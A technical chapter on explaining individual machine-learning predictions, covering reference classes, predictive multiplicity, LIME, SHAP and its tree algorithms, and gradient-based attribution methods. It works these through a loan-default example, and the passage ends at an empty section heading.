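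A factor can also be relevant to an outcome without causing it. A sudden fall in a barometer's reading makes a storm more probable but doesn't cause it. Salmon answered that a widespread drop in air pressure "screens off" the barometer, meaning that for someone who knows about the drop, the reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. If job loss causes both the debt and the missed payment, employment records might screen off the debt in the same way. A bank without those records can't find this out from its model.

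Hempel and Salmon were writing about events such as recoveries and storms, whereas the applicant is asking about a number. A finished loan model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a complete printout of the calculation would meet Hempel's standard, since the 0.80 would follow from it with certainty. But if the model were a large forest or network, nobody could use the printout. Salmon's approach seems better suited to a model's output, because it requires identifying which inputs make a difference and compared with what.

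On this account, a fact that lowers an event's probability is also relevant to explaining it, so a borrower's steady job could be part of the explanation of his default. That sounds odd for an event, but it isn't a problem when explaining a prediction. If an applicant's predicted probability of default was 0.80 and would have been 0.90 without a steady job, the job clearly belongs in an explanation of why the prediction was 0.80.

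### One applicant, many groups

Salmon's comparison needs a reference class, and every applicant belongs to many. Suppose the refused applicant is a teacher, and that 10% of teachers default, while 80% of people with both problems do. The bank could look at teachers with both problems, but it may have records of only three.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates this difficulty with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can estimate this risk from the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. The estimate depends on which characteristics the insurer chose, and it ignores anything else the insurer knows about Sam. Adding more characteristics might lead to a stable figure, but Dawid sees little evidence that it does, and eventually no one else matches Sam. Developers of a predictive model face the same problem, and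 they deal with it, perhaps without noticing, when they choose the features and the past cases.

Calibration doesn't show that a predicted probability is correct for one person. Dawid considers a very demanding form of calibration, in which the forecasts match the outcomes in every subgroup that the available information can pick out. Any two sets of forecasts that meet this standard with the same information must converge as cases accumulate. But a forecaster could change the numbers for a finite set of people and still meet the standard, so it never determines the correct value for a particular applicant. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) points out that one person's outcome can't determine that person's risk either. If the refused applicant borrows elsewhere and repays, the 0.80 may still have been reasonable.

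Dawid even says that objective individual risks don't exist. He still accepts forecasters talking about a person's risk if they say what they mean by it and their past forecasts have matched outcomes. The risk is then relative to the information they used. If a lender later learned from employment records that some of the applicants given 0.80 were riskier than others, the earlier prediction would not have been a mistake, but the lender should use the new figures.

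### Equally good models, different probabilities

Even with the features and past cases fixed, developers may be able to fit several models that perform about equally well but disagree about individual people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) called this predictive multiplicity and defined it for models that give yes-or-no answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended the idea to probabilities. It compared two models on an artificial dataset of 400 cases, with log losses of 0.41 and 0.42 and AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. The models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every case, but for one case the predicted probability was 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under the other. A lender using a threshold of 35% would grant the loan under one model and refuse it under the other.

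They then used real data, including records on breast cancer, apnea and rearrest. For each person, they refitted a logistic regression many times, forcing it to give that person a probability at or beyond some target, such as 0.10 or 0.90. They kept the models whose training loss was within 1% of the original's and called these competing models. The table shows how often their probabilities differed from the original's by at least 20 percentage points.

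| Prediction task | Share of people for whom at least one competing model differed this much | Largest share for whom any single competing model differed this much |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The larger figures describe a worst case, since they allow a different competing model for each person. In the apnea task, almost everyone could have received a very different probability from some competing model, but switching to any one of those models would have changed few people's probabilities that much. Such a switch might hardly affect a hospital's plan for its total number of beds, but it could greatly change an individual patient's probability. These conflicts between models can also be more common in some groups than in others. In the rearrest task, 39% of African Americans, 49% of Caucasians and 98% of Hispanics had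 at least one competing model that gave them a very different probability.

The comparison used training data, so some of the competing models might have done worse on new cases. But all of them were logistic regressions, so even simple models can give the same person different probabilities. A person's predicted probability may be 0.80 partly because the developers happened to pick this model, and retraining can change the attribution list as well as the probability.

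One response is to report what Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any competing model gives a person. If the refused applicant's range were 0.62 to 0.88, the lender would refuse under every competing model. If it were 0.25 to 0.55, the expected value of the loan would run from 10 to −20, and the lender could pass the case to a human expert. The range depends on choices such as how much worse than the original a model may be and still count as competing.

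Another response is to average the models' predictions. The average of 9.3% and 40.0% is about 25%, which is below the lender's threshold and depends less on which model the developers happened to train. Dawid warns that combining forecasters' probabilities is far from simple, because the result should depend on how much information the forecasters share. If two forecasters with different evidence both give a probability of 0.80, their combined evidence may justify a higher one. Models trained on the same records share most of their information, so a plain average of their predictions is easier to defend. But averaging does not add the employment records that all the models lack. It can also make the reasons for a prediction harder to find, as averaging trees does in a random forest.

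## How do LIME and SHAP divide a prediction by varying its inputs?

If we measure each feature's share in a prediction by removing it and seeing how far the prediction falls, the shares may not add up to the features' combined effect. The refused applicant in the loan example has a predicted probability of default of 0.80. Without the missed payment it would be 0.20, a drop of 0.60, and without the debt it would be 0.30, a drop of 0.50. These drops add up to 1.10, but her prediction is only 0.70 above the 0.10 that an applicant with neither problem gets.

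Debt alone adds 0.10 and a missed payment alone adds 0.20, for a total of 0.30. The other 0.40 appears only when an applicant has both problems, an effect statisticians call an interaction. Removing either problem removes the whole interaction, so the two drops together count it twice, which accounts for the excess. Adding each problem separately to a clean record leaves the interaction out.

Each drop is still the correct effect of changing one input. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, correcting the record would lower the prediction by 0.60. But the two drops can't both be shares of 0.70.

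Removal can also give inputs too little credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is. Hiding either 1 alone doesn't change the answer, so removal makes both look irrelevant. The same would happen with a loan model that gave 0.80 to anyone with at least one of the two problems. The applicant's shares would both be zero, although her prediction would be 0.70 above that of someone with a clean record.

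Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that an explanation has to take account of every subset of the features. It also needs a rule for dividing the features' joint effects among them. LIME produces a division as a by-product of fitting a simple formula to the model, while SHAP starts from an explicit rule.

### Fitting a simple formula with LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the opaque model near one case with a surrogate, a formula simple enough to read.

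Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image, even if the model uses less readable inputs. LIME makes many variations of the case by switching some of these parts off at random, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution list.

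The textbook chapter *LIME* applies this to a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", to which a model assigns a 0.99 probability of being spam. In the variations the chapter lists, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is present and falls to 0.17 when it is missing. A variation missing one of the seven words gets a weight of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and variations missing more words get lower weights. The fitted formula gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient and "visit" a coefficient of zero.

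In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, π stands for the closeness weights, L measures how badly g imitates f, and Ω penalises complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues use, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the variations z:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = e^(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the variation and the original case. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω limits how many features the formula may use. Using 5,000 variations to explain one prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

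### The loan example at different widths

For the loan model, the surrogate has the form

g = starting value + a × (high debt) + b × (missed payment)

where each feature is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not. There are only four possible variations, so LIME can use all of them and no sampling error arises.

If all four cases count equally, the best fit has a = 0.30, b = 0.40 and a starting value of 0. The coefficient for debt, a, is the average prediction with high debt, (0.20 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.50, minus the average without it, (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20. This formula predicts 0.70 for the applicant instead of 0.80, and it is also off by 0.10 in each of the other three cases.

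Suppose the case farthest from the applicant, the one with neither problem, gets no weight. The formula can then match the other three cases exactly. It gives 0.50 for debt and 0.60 for the missed payment, the amounts by which the prediction drops when each is removed alone. Its starting value is −0.30, so it predicts a negative probability for someone with neither problem.

Both lists come from the same model and the same applicant. They differ because high debt adds 0.50 for people with a missed payment and only 0.10 for people without one, and LIME's coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects. If every change to the applicant's record multiplies a variation's weight by q, the coefficient for debt is

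(0.50 + 0.10q) / (1 + q)

This equals 0.30 when q is 1 and approaches 0.50 as q approaches 0. A narrow neighbourhood therefore gives debt's effect on the prediction for people who, like the applicant, have missed a payment, while a wide one gives its average effect over people with and without a missed payment. Nothing in the model makes either neighbourhood the correct one.

In practice, the width is usually left at its default. The chapter *LIME* reports that the Python program for tables sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and asks where the 0.75 comes from. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this program, whose weight formula divides by 2σ² instead of σ². With two columns, q is then about 0.64, and the applicant's list would be 0.34 for debt and 0.44 for the missed payment.

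The width can even change a coefficient's sign. In the loan example, this would happen if high debt raised the prediction for people with a missed payment but lowered it by more for people without one. In a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the coefficient for colour intensity was negative at some widths and positive at others. Someone who saw the list of coefficients for only one width couldn't tell from it that the sign changes at another.

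Analysts have little to guide their choice of settings. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width where the model's predictions change in a highly non-linear way, but adds that it is difficult, if not impossible, to choose a reasonable width without knowing how they change. Analysts usually don't know this about an opaque model. They also have no true list to compare the results with, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out. Settings vary a lot as a result. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and 200 variations, whereas the defaults for a table with 20 columns would be a width of 3.35 and 5,000 variations. The two programs may measure distance slightly differently, but the gap is still large.

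Some methods choose the width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes OptiLIME, which looks for a width that balances stability (repeated runs give similar lists) against fidelity (the surrogate imitates the model well). This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which average of 0.10 and 0.50 the applicant should receive.

LIME can also be unstable when there are too many features to try every variation. It then draws variations at random, so two runs on the same case can return different lists. A narrow width tends to make this worse because many variations already lie so far from the case that, as *Green LIME* notes, their weight is barely above zero. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and difficult tuning as weaknesses of LIME.

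Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear formula may not be faithful to the model if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the variations and showing the result to the user. In the equally weighted loan example, the formula misses every case by 0.10, which seems worth printing next to the list.

### Averaging over orders with Shapley values

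SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Shapley's rule needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The loan example uses the simplest kind, in which any problem not in S counts as absent. So v is 0.10 for the empty set, 0.20 for debt, 0.30 for the missed payment and 0.80 for both. The rule adds the features to S one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in v. Because this credit depends on the order, the rule averages it over all orders.

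| Order | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| debt, then missed payment | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| missed payment, then debt | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Written out, the two shares are

debt = ((0.20 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.30)) / 2 = 0.30

missed payment = ((0.30 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.20)) / 2 = 0.40

The SHAP values add up to 0.70, the difference between the applicant's prediction and the reference prediction. This property, called completeness, holds for any model because changing all the inputs, in any order, moves the prediction from the reference value to the applicant's.

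For n features, the share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

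Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that splitting every interaction equally among the features involved gives the same numbers. Debt is credited with the 0.10 it adds alone, the missed payment with its 0.20, and each with half of the 0.40 interaction. They argue that the split should be equal because the interaction wouldn't exist if any one of the features were missing. This is reasonable, but a loan officer who sees debt as normal and the missed payment as the warning sign might want to divide the 0.40 differently.

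### Four requirements and one rule

The usual defence of Shapley's rule is that only it meets four requirements, or axioms. The shares must add up to the total (completeness). Two features that have the same effect in every combination must get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that never changes the output must get zero (the dummy axiom). If a prediction is the sum of two models' predictions, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in the two models (additivity).

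| Rule | Debt | Missed payment | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop when the feature is removed | 0.50 | 0.60 | completeness |
| always enter debt first | 0.10 | 0.60 | symmetry |
| equal shares for all features | 0.35 | 0.35 | dummy |
| in proportion to what each feature adds alone | 0.23 | 0.47 | additivity |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.40 | none |

Equal shares would give credit even to a feature that the model ignores, such as the day of the week. Additivity is harder to justify from the applicant's point of view, but it is useful for forests because it makes a forest's list of shares the average of the lists for its trees.

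The theorem takes the value function as given, so a different way of treating unknown features can produce a different list that also satisfies all four axioms. Shapley also proved it for fair division in games, not for explanations. A reader who only wants to know what would happen if the bank corrected the missed payment has no reason to require completeness, and would find the drop of 0.60 more useful.

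Before SHAP, Lipovetsky and Conklin applied Shapley values to linear regression in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko used them in 2010 to explain single predictions of any classifier. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP and showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. It also proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that features absent from the case get zero. Consistency means that a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

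Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two short stories. In the first, a patient's sickness score is 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 each, while measuring each symptom's effect by removing it gives −3 each. In the second, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earn $5 for the best result. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is weak evidence for SHAP as an explanation. The study compared only the most common answers, among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second. The participants already understood the simple rules, and their task was to divide credit, which is what Shapley's rule was designed for. The study did not test whether a SHAP list helps people understand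 a model they can't follow.

### KernelSHAP and LIME's regression

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's own fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the weights are right. A variation that keeps k of the n features must have the weight

π = (n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for variations that keep one or three features and 0.125 for those that keep two. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the case, but these rise again towards the far end. They are infinite for k = 0 and k = n, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains how programs handle this. They require the surrogate to match the reference prediction and the explained prediction exactly, and the second of these requirements amounts to completeness. The resulting method is called KernelSHAP.

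In the loan example, the starting value must therefore be 0.10 and the shares must add up to 0.70. The two cases with one problem have equal weights, and the best compromise between them is 0.30 for debt and 0.40 for the missed payment. The next table compares this surrogate with the two from LIME.

| Case | Model | LIME, farthest case ignored | LIME, equal weights | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
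| high debt only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| missed payment only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

None of these formulas can match all four cases, because a formula that only adds separate shares cannot represent an interaction. SHAP is exact for the applicant and the reference case but wrong by 0.20 for each of the two cases in between. A different model that actually gave 0.40 for debt alone and 0.50 for a missed payment alone would have the same SHAP list for this applicant.

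LIME with equal weights gives the same shares as SHAP here only because there are two features. Suppose a third problem exists and the probability rises by 0.60 only when all three occur together. SHAP gives each problem 0.20, while LIME with equal weights gives each 0.15 and leaves a quarter of the increase unexplained.

### When the lists match the model exactly

The methods agree when the features do not interact. Suppose the loan model gave 0.40 for both problems together instead of 0.80. Debt would then add 0.10 and a missed payment 0.20 in every combination. Removal, SHAP and LIME at any width would all return these two numbers, and a reader could rebuild the whole table from them.

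A model is called additive if each feature contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. Linear models are the simplest example. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's SHAP value as its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each 1,000 of debt adds 0.01 to the prediction, and the average debt is 12,000, then debt has a SHAP value of 0.18 for an applicant who owes 30,000. An additive model may also use curves, in which case the SHAP value is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height.

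Whether the attributions match the model's own terms depends on the scale. Logistic regression adds up log-odds, so attributions in log-odds recover its terms exactly. For the loan model without its extra term for the combination of debt and a missed payment, SHAP would return 0.811 for debt and 1.350 for the missed payment. On the probability scale, this model gives the applicant 0.49. Debt adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.19 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.145.

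LIME has an extra difficulty with numerical features, because its program for tables sorts their values into bins, by default four per feature with equal numbers of past cases. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that two people whose values fall in the same bins get the same list, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. They also proved that, for additive models, LIME treats each feature separately and gives zero to features the model ignores.

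For linear models, however, LIME's coefficient for a feature also depends on the bins. It equals the model's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the person's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the applicant earns 55. With four bins, hers runs from 50 to 75 and averages 62.5, compared with 45.8 for the others, so LIME gives income a nonzero coefficient. With five bins, hers runs from 40 to 60 and averages 50, the same as the others, so LIME gives income zero however much the model relies on it. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed four bins to five for a linear model with ten features, all ten of LIME's coefficients fell to nearly zero.

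### The cost of trying every subset

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have four subsets, and 20 have 1,048,576. If v(S) is an average over 100 reference cases, 20 features require about 105 million predictions for one applicant.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by sampling. For each feature, they draw a random order of the features and a random reference case, run the model just before and after the feature enters, and record the change in the prediction. The average of many changes approaches the Shapley value. In the loan example, each draw for debt gives 0.10 or 0.50 with equal chance, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.02.

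In the worst case, keeping 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true shares was calculated to need about 65,000 draws per feature, however many features there are. With 20 features and two predictions per draw, that makes 2.6 million predictions, more than the exact calculation needs with a single reference case. Real models were easier than the worst case, and about 1,000 draws per feature gave fairly small errors. The method was less practical for a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted model took over an hour on a laptop of the time.

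KernelSHAP estimates all the shares together from a sample of subsets. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model. However, if the sample is too small, the individual shares can be wrong, and checking their sum won't reveal the error because the method forces them to add up correctly.

A common improvement is to sample subsets in pairs, each with its complement, which contains all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for complementary subsets, and pairing removes everything else from the calculation. In the loan example, the output with both problems exceeds the output with neither by 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the output with only the missed payment exceeds the output with only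 the debt by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The two shares must therefore have a sum of 0.70 and a difference of 0.10, which gives 0.40 for the missed payment and 0.30 for the debt.

*PolySHAP* (2026) gives a related explanation. It extends KernelSHAP's formula with terms for interactions, and shows that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a version with a term for every pair of features. Its estimates were more accurate than those from KernelSHAP and from sampling random orders. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, their method, OddSHAP, was the most accurate when it could run the model many times. However, *PolySHAP* cites a 2025 benchmark that still placed KernelSHAP and the sampling of orders among the four most accurate estimators. All these comparisons measure how close the estimates come to the exact Shapley values, not how well those values explain the prediction.

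### The shortcut for trees

For some models, computing exact Shapley values is one of a class of counting problems (#P-hard) that have no known fast general method. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) says that exact calculation is generally feasible only if the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit, and lists linear models, decision trees and a few other types. Trees matter most in practice because random forests and other tree-based models are widely used on tables of data.

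TreeSHAP, the best-known algorithm for tree models, uses the fact that whether a case reaches a final group depends only on the questions that lead to that group. By additivity, a program can treat each group as a separate small model, which returns the group's prediction for cases that reach it and zero for all others, and then add up the shares. If the loan table is a tree with four final groups, the calculation for the applicant looks like this:

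| Final group | Prediction | Share of debt | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| high debt only | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| missed payment only | 0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| both | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| total | | +0.30 | +0.40 |

The missed payment gets −0.10 in the second row because adding it moves the applicant out of that group if debt has already been added. The totals are the same Shapley values as before. A path with five questions involves at most five features, even if the forest uses hundreds. The number of steps TreeSHAP takes grows with the number of trees, the number of final groups per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 final groups each and a depth of five, that is on the order of 500 × 32 × 25 = 400,000 steps.

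SHAP for decision trees has two common versions, which treat unknown features differently. Path-dependent SHAP uses information stored in the tree, while background SHAP uses a separate set of reference cases. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent version can give different attributions for two trees that make identical predictions, but people use it more because it is faster. Its speed advantage may be shrinking, because *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents an algorithm that rewrites the trees and the whole reference set as a logical formula and computes background SHAP in linear time.

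Other recent work speeds up the calculation for very large models. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tested several programs on text-classification models with 24,000 to 181,000 final groups and trees up to 100 levels deep. The original TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case. The paper's method was 15 to 30 times faster than that, and two to four times faster than Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier improvement that *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes as numerically unstable. To check for such instability, *QuadraSHAP* measured how far the shares were from adding up to the required total. A gap reveals an error here because an exact algorithm doesn't force the shares to match that total.

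A lender that uses a forest can therefore provide exact SHAP values for every decision with little computation. Large neural networks generally lack such a structure, so their users have to accept estimates or use methods that rely on the network's internal calculations.

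## How are the predictions of neural networks and language models attributed to their inputs?

LIME and SHAP work by changing a model's inputs and running it again, which takes a lot of computation when the input is an image with 10,000 pixels or a long text. For a neural network, anyone who has the weights can compute how steeply the output rises or falls with every input with less computation, in a single pass backwards through the layers. Training uses this kind of computation to adjust the weights.

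### Gradients

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. If an extra 100 of debt raises a predicted probability from 0.800 to 0.802, the gradient is about 0.00002 per unit of debt.

The loan example has only yes/no features, so it needs a formula that also covers the values in between. The simplest one that reproduces the four rows of the table is

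f(d, m) = 0.10 + 0.10d + 0.20m + 0.40dm

where d is 1 for high debt and m is 1 for a recent missed payment. Both are 1 for the refused applicant. Her gradient for debt is 0.10 + 0.40m = 0.50, and her gradient for the missed payment is 0.20 + 0.40d = 0.60. These are the same numbers as the drops from removing one problem at a time, and they have the same defect: they add up to 1.10 instead of 0.70.

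Analysts often multiply each input's gradient by the input's value. A gradient per pound is 1,000 times smaller than a gradient per thousand pounds, but the product is the same in either unit. For a linear formula, the product is the feature's term, its coefficient times its value.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example in which both the gradient and the product fail:

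f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network can use it to compute a function f that equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. If x is 2 and the reference input is 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and x should get all the credit because it is the only input. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0.

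The gradient is correct about small changes, since moving x slightly would leave the output at 1, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0. This flattening, called saturation, is common in models that return probabilities. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.80 by about 0.016 but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Working in log-odds removes the flattening at the output, though other parts of the network may still saturate.

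Gradient times input can also give an input far too much credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU that outputs x − 10 when x exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise. At x = 9.99, the output is 0 and x gets no credit. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but x gets a credit of 10.01 because the gradient is now 1.

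### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over the whole route from the reference input to the case. The share of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

Here x is the case, x' is the reference input, and α runs from 0 at x' to 1 at x. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x' to x. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance from x' to x is 2, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

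The shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the reference input. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, each input changes by (x_i − x'_i)dα, and the output changes by the sum of these input changes, each multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to that input. Adding up the output changes over all the steps from the reference input to the case gives the full difference. Shapley values also have this property, called completeness.

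For the refused applicant, d and m both equal α along the line. The average of 0.10 + 0.40α is 0.30, and the average of 0.20 + 0.40α is 0.40, so Integrated Gradients returns the same list as SHAP. The results match because the line splits a product of two yes/no features equally. They can differ for other functions. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire increase of 1 to the first input because it is the smaller one all the way along the line, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

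The straight line also passes through cases that can't exist, such as an applicant with half a missed payment, and the result depends on the model's output for them. Suppose the formula contained 0.40d²m instead of 0.40dm. The four rows of the table and the SHAP values computed from them would stay the same, but Integrated Gradients would give 0.37 to debt and 0.33 to the missed payment, reversing their order. The problem matters less for pixels and amounts of money, where intermediate values are at least possible.

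A program approximates the integral by taking a number of steps along the line and computing the gradient at each. With five steps in the saturated example, x takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at two of these points, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A developer can detect this error because the total should be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if necessary. By comparison, adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the model for just one of the orders that Shapley's rule averages over.

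They also proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric inputs alike, though they acknowledged that averages over several paths can too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four new sets of axioms and proves that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies each set. As with Shapley values, such proofs help only someone who already accepts the axioms.

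### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and hands it back, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity relevance and require its total to stay the same in every layer. In their basic rule, a neuron k passes its relevance R_k to an input neuron i in proportion to what i contributed:

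R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to neuron k. Suppose k has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one neuron and −1 from another. These contributions sum to 2, so the first neuron gets a relevance of 2 × 3/2 = 3 and the second gets 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. The total relevance is still 2, and the negative value shows that the second neuron counted against the result.

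Keeping the total constant does not by itself make the shares meaningful. Bach and colleagues point out that one could also split the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. The shares would then be 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, but they would hide that the second neuron lowered the output.

The basic rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same relevance of 2 is split into shares of 60 and −58. A common remedy is to enlarge the denominator slightly. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied LRP to images of tissue, added 1 to the denominator's absolute value in the last layer. In our example, this would reduce the shares to about 5.5 and −5.3. But they would sum to about 0.2 instead of 2, so most of the relevance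 would be lost.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activity with its activity for the reference input. In the saturated example, as x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, falls from 1 to −1, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT replaces the ReLU's gradient, which is 0 at x = 2, with the ratio of the output change to the input change, −1/−2 = 0.5. The two subtractions in the formula each reverse the sign, so x gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer but needs many gradients, while DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

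This speed has a cost. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two small networks that give the same output for every input but compute it differently:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. With a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the left network and 2 and −1 for the right. LRP, too, can give different attributions for networks that always make the same predictions. This is a weakness for an applicant who wants to know how her data affected the prediction. She would have good reason to object if her attributions depended on internal structure that makes no difference to any prediction, though an engineer studying one particular network might mind less.

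### How to read a heat map

An attribution list for an image has one number per pixel, usually shown as a colour. In the tissue study, the maps are scaled from −1 to 1, with red pixels counting towards the class and blue pixels against it. If a program scales each image separately, the strongest pixel gets the deepest colour in every image, even where its effect was small. Other maps show only absolute values, so evidence for and against the class looks the same.

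A coloured patch shows where the evidence is but not which property of the patch mattered, such as its texture or its outline. The pattern of values sometimes hints at the property. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive values and their interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network responded mainly to the boundaries. The researchers used a black reference image, as is common. With this reference, black pixels always get a value of zero because they do not differ from it.

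An attribution map that covers the object may also be wrong. In a picture of a butterfly, the map assigned some of the credit to the leaf the butterfly was sitting on, which the network may really have used as evidence. A map that highlighted the snow behind a wolf would look wrong but might describe the classifier correctly.

### Scrambling the network

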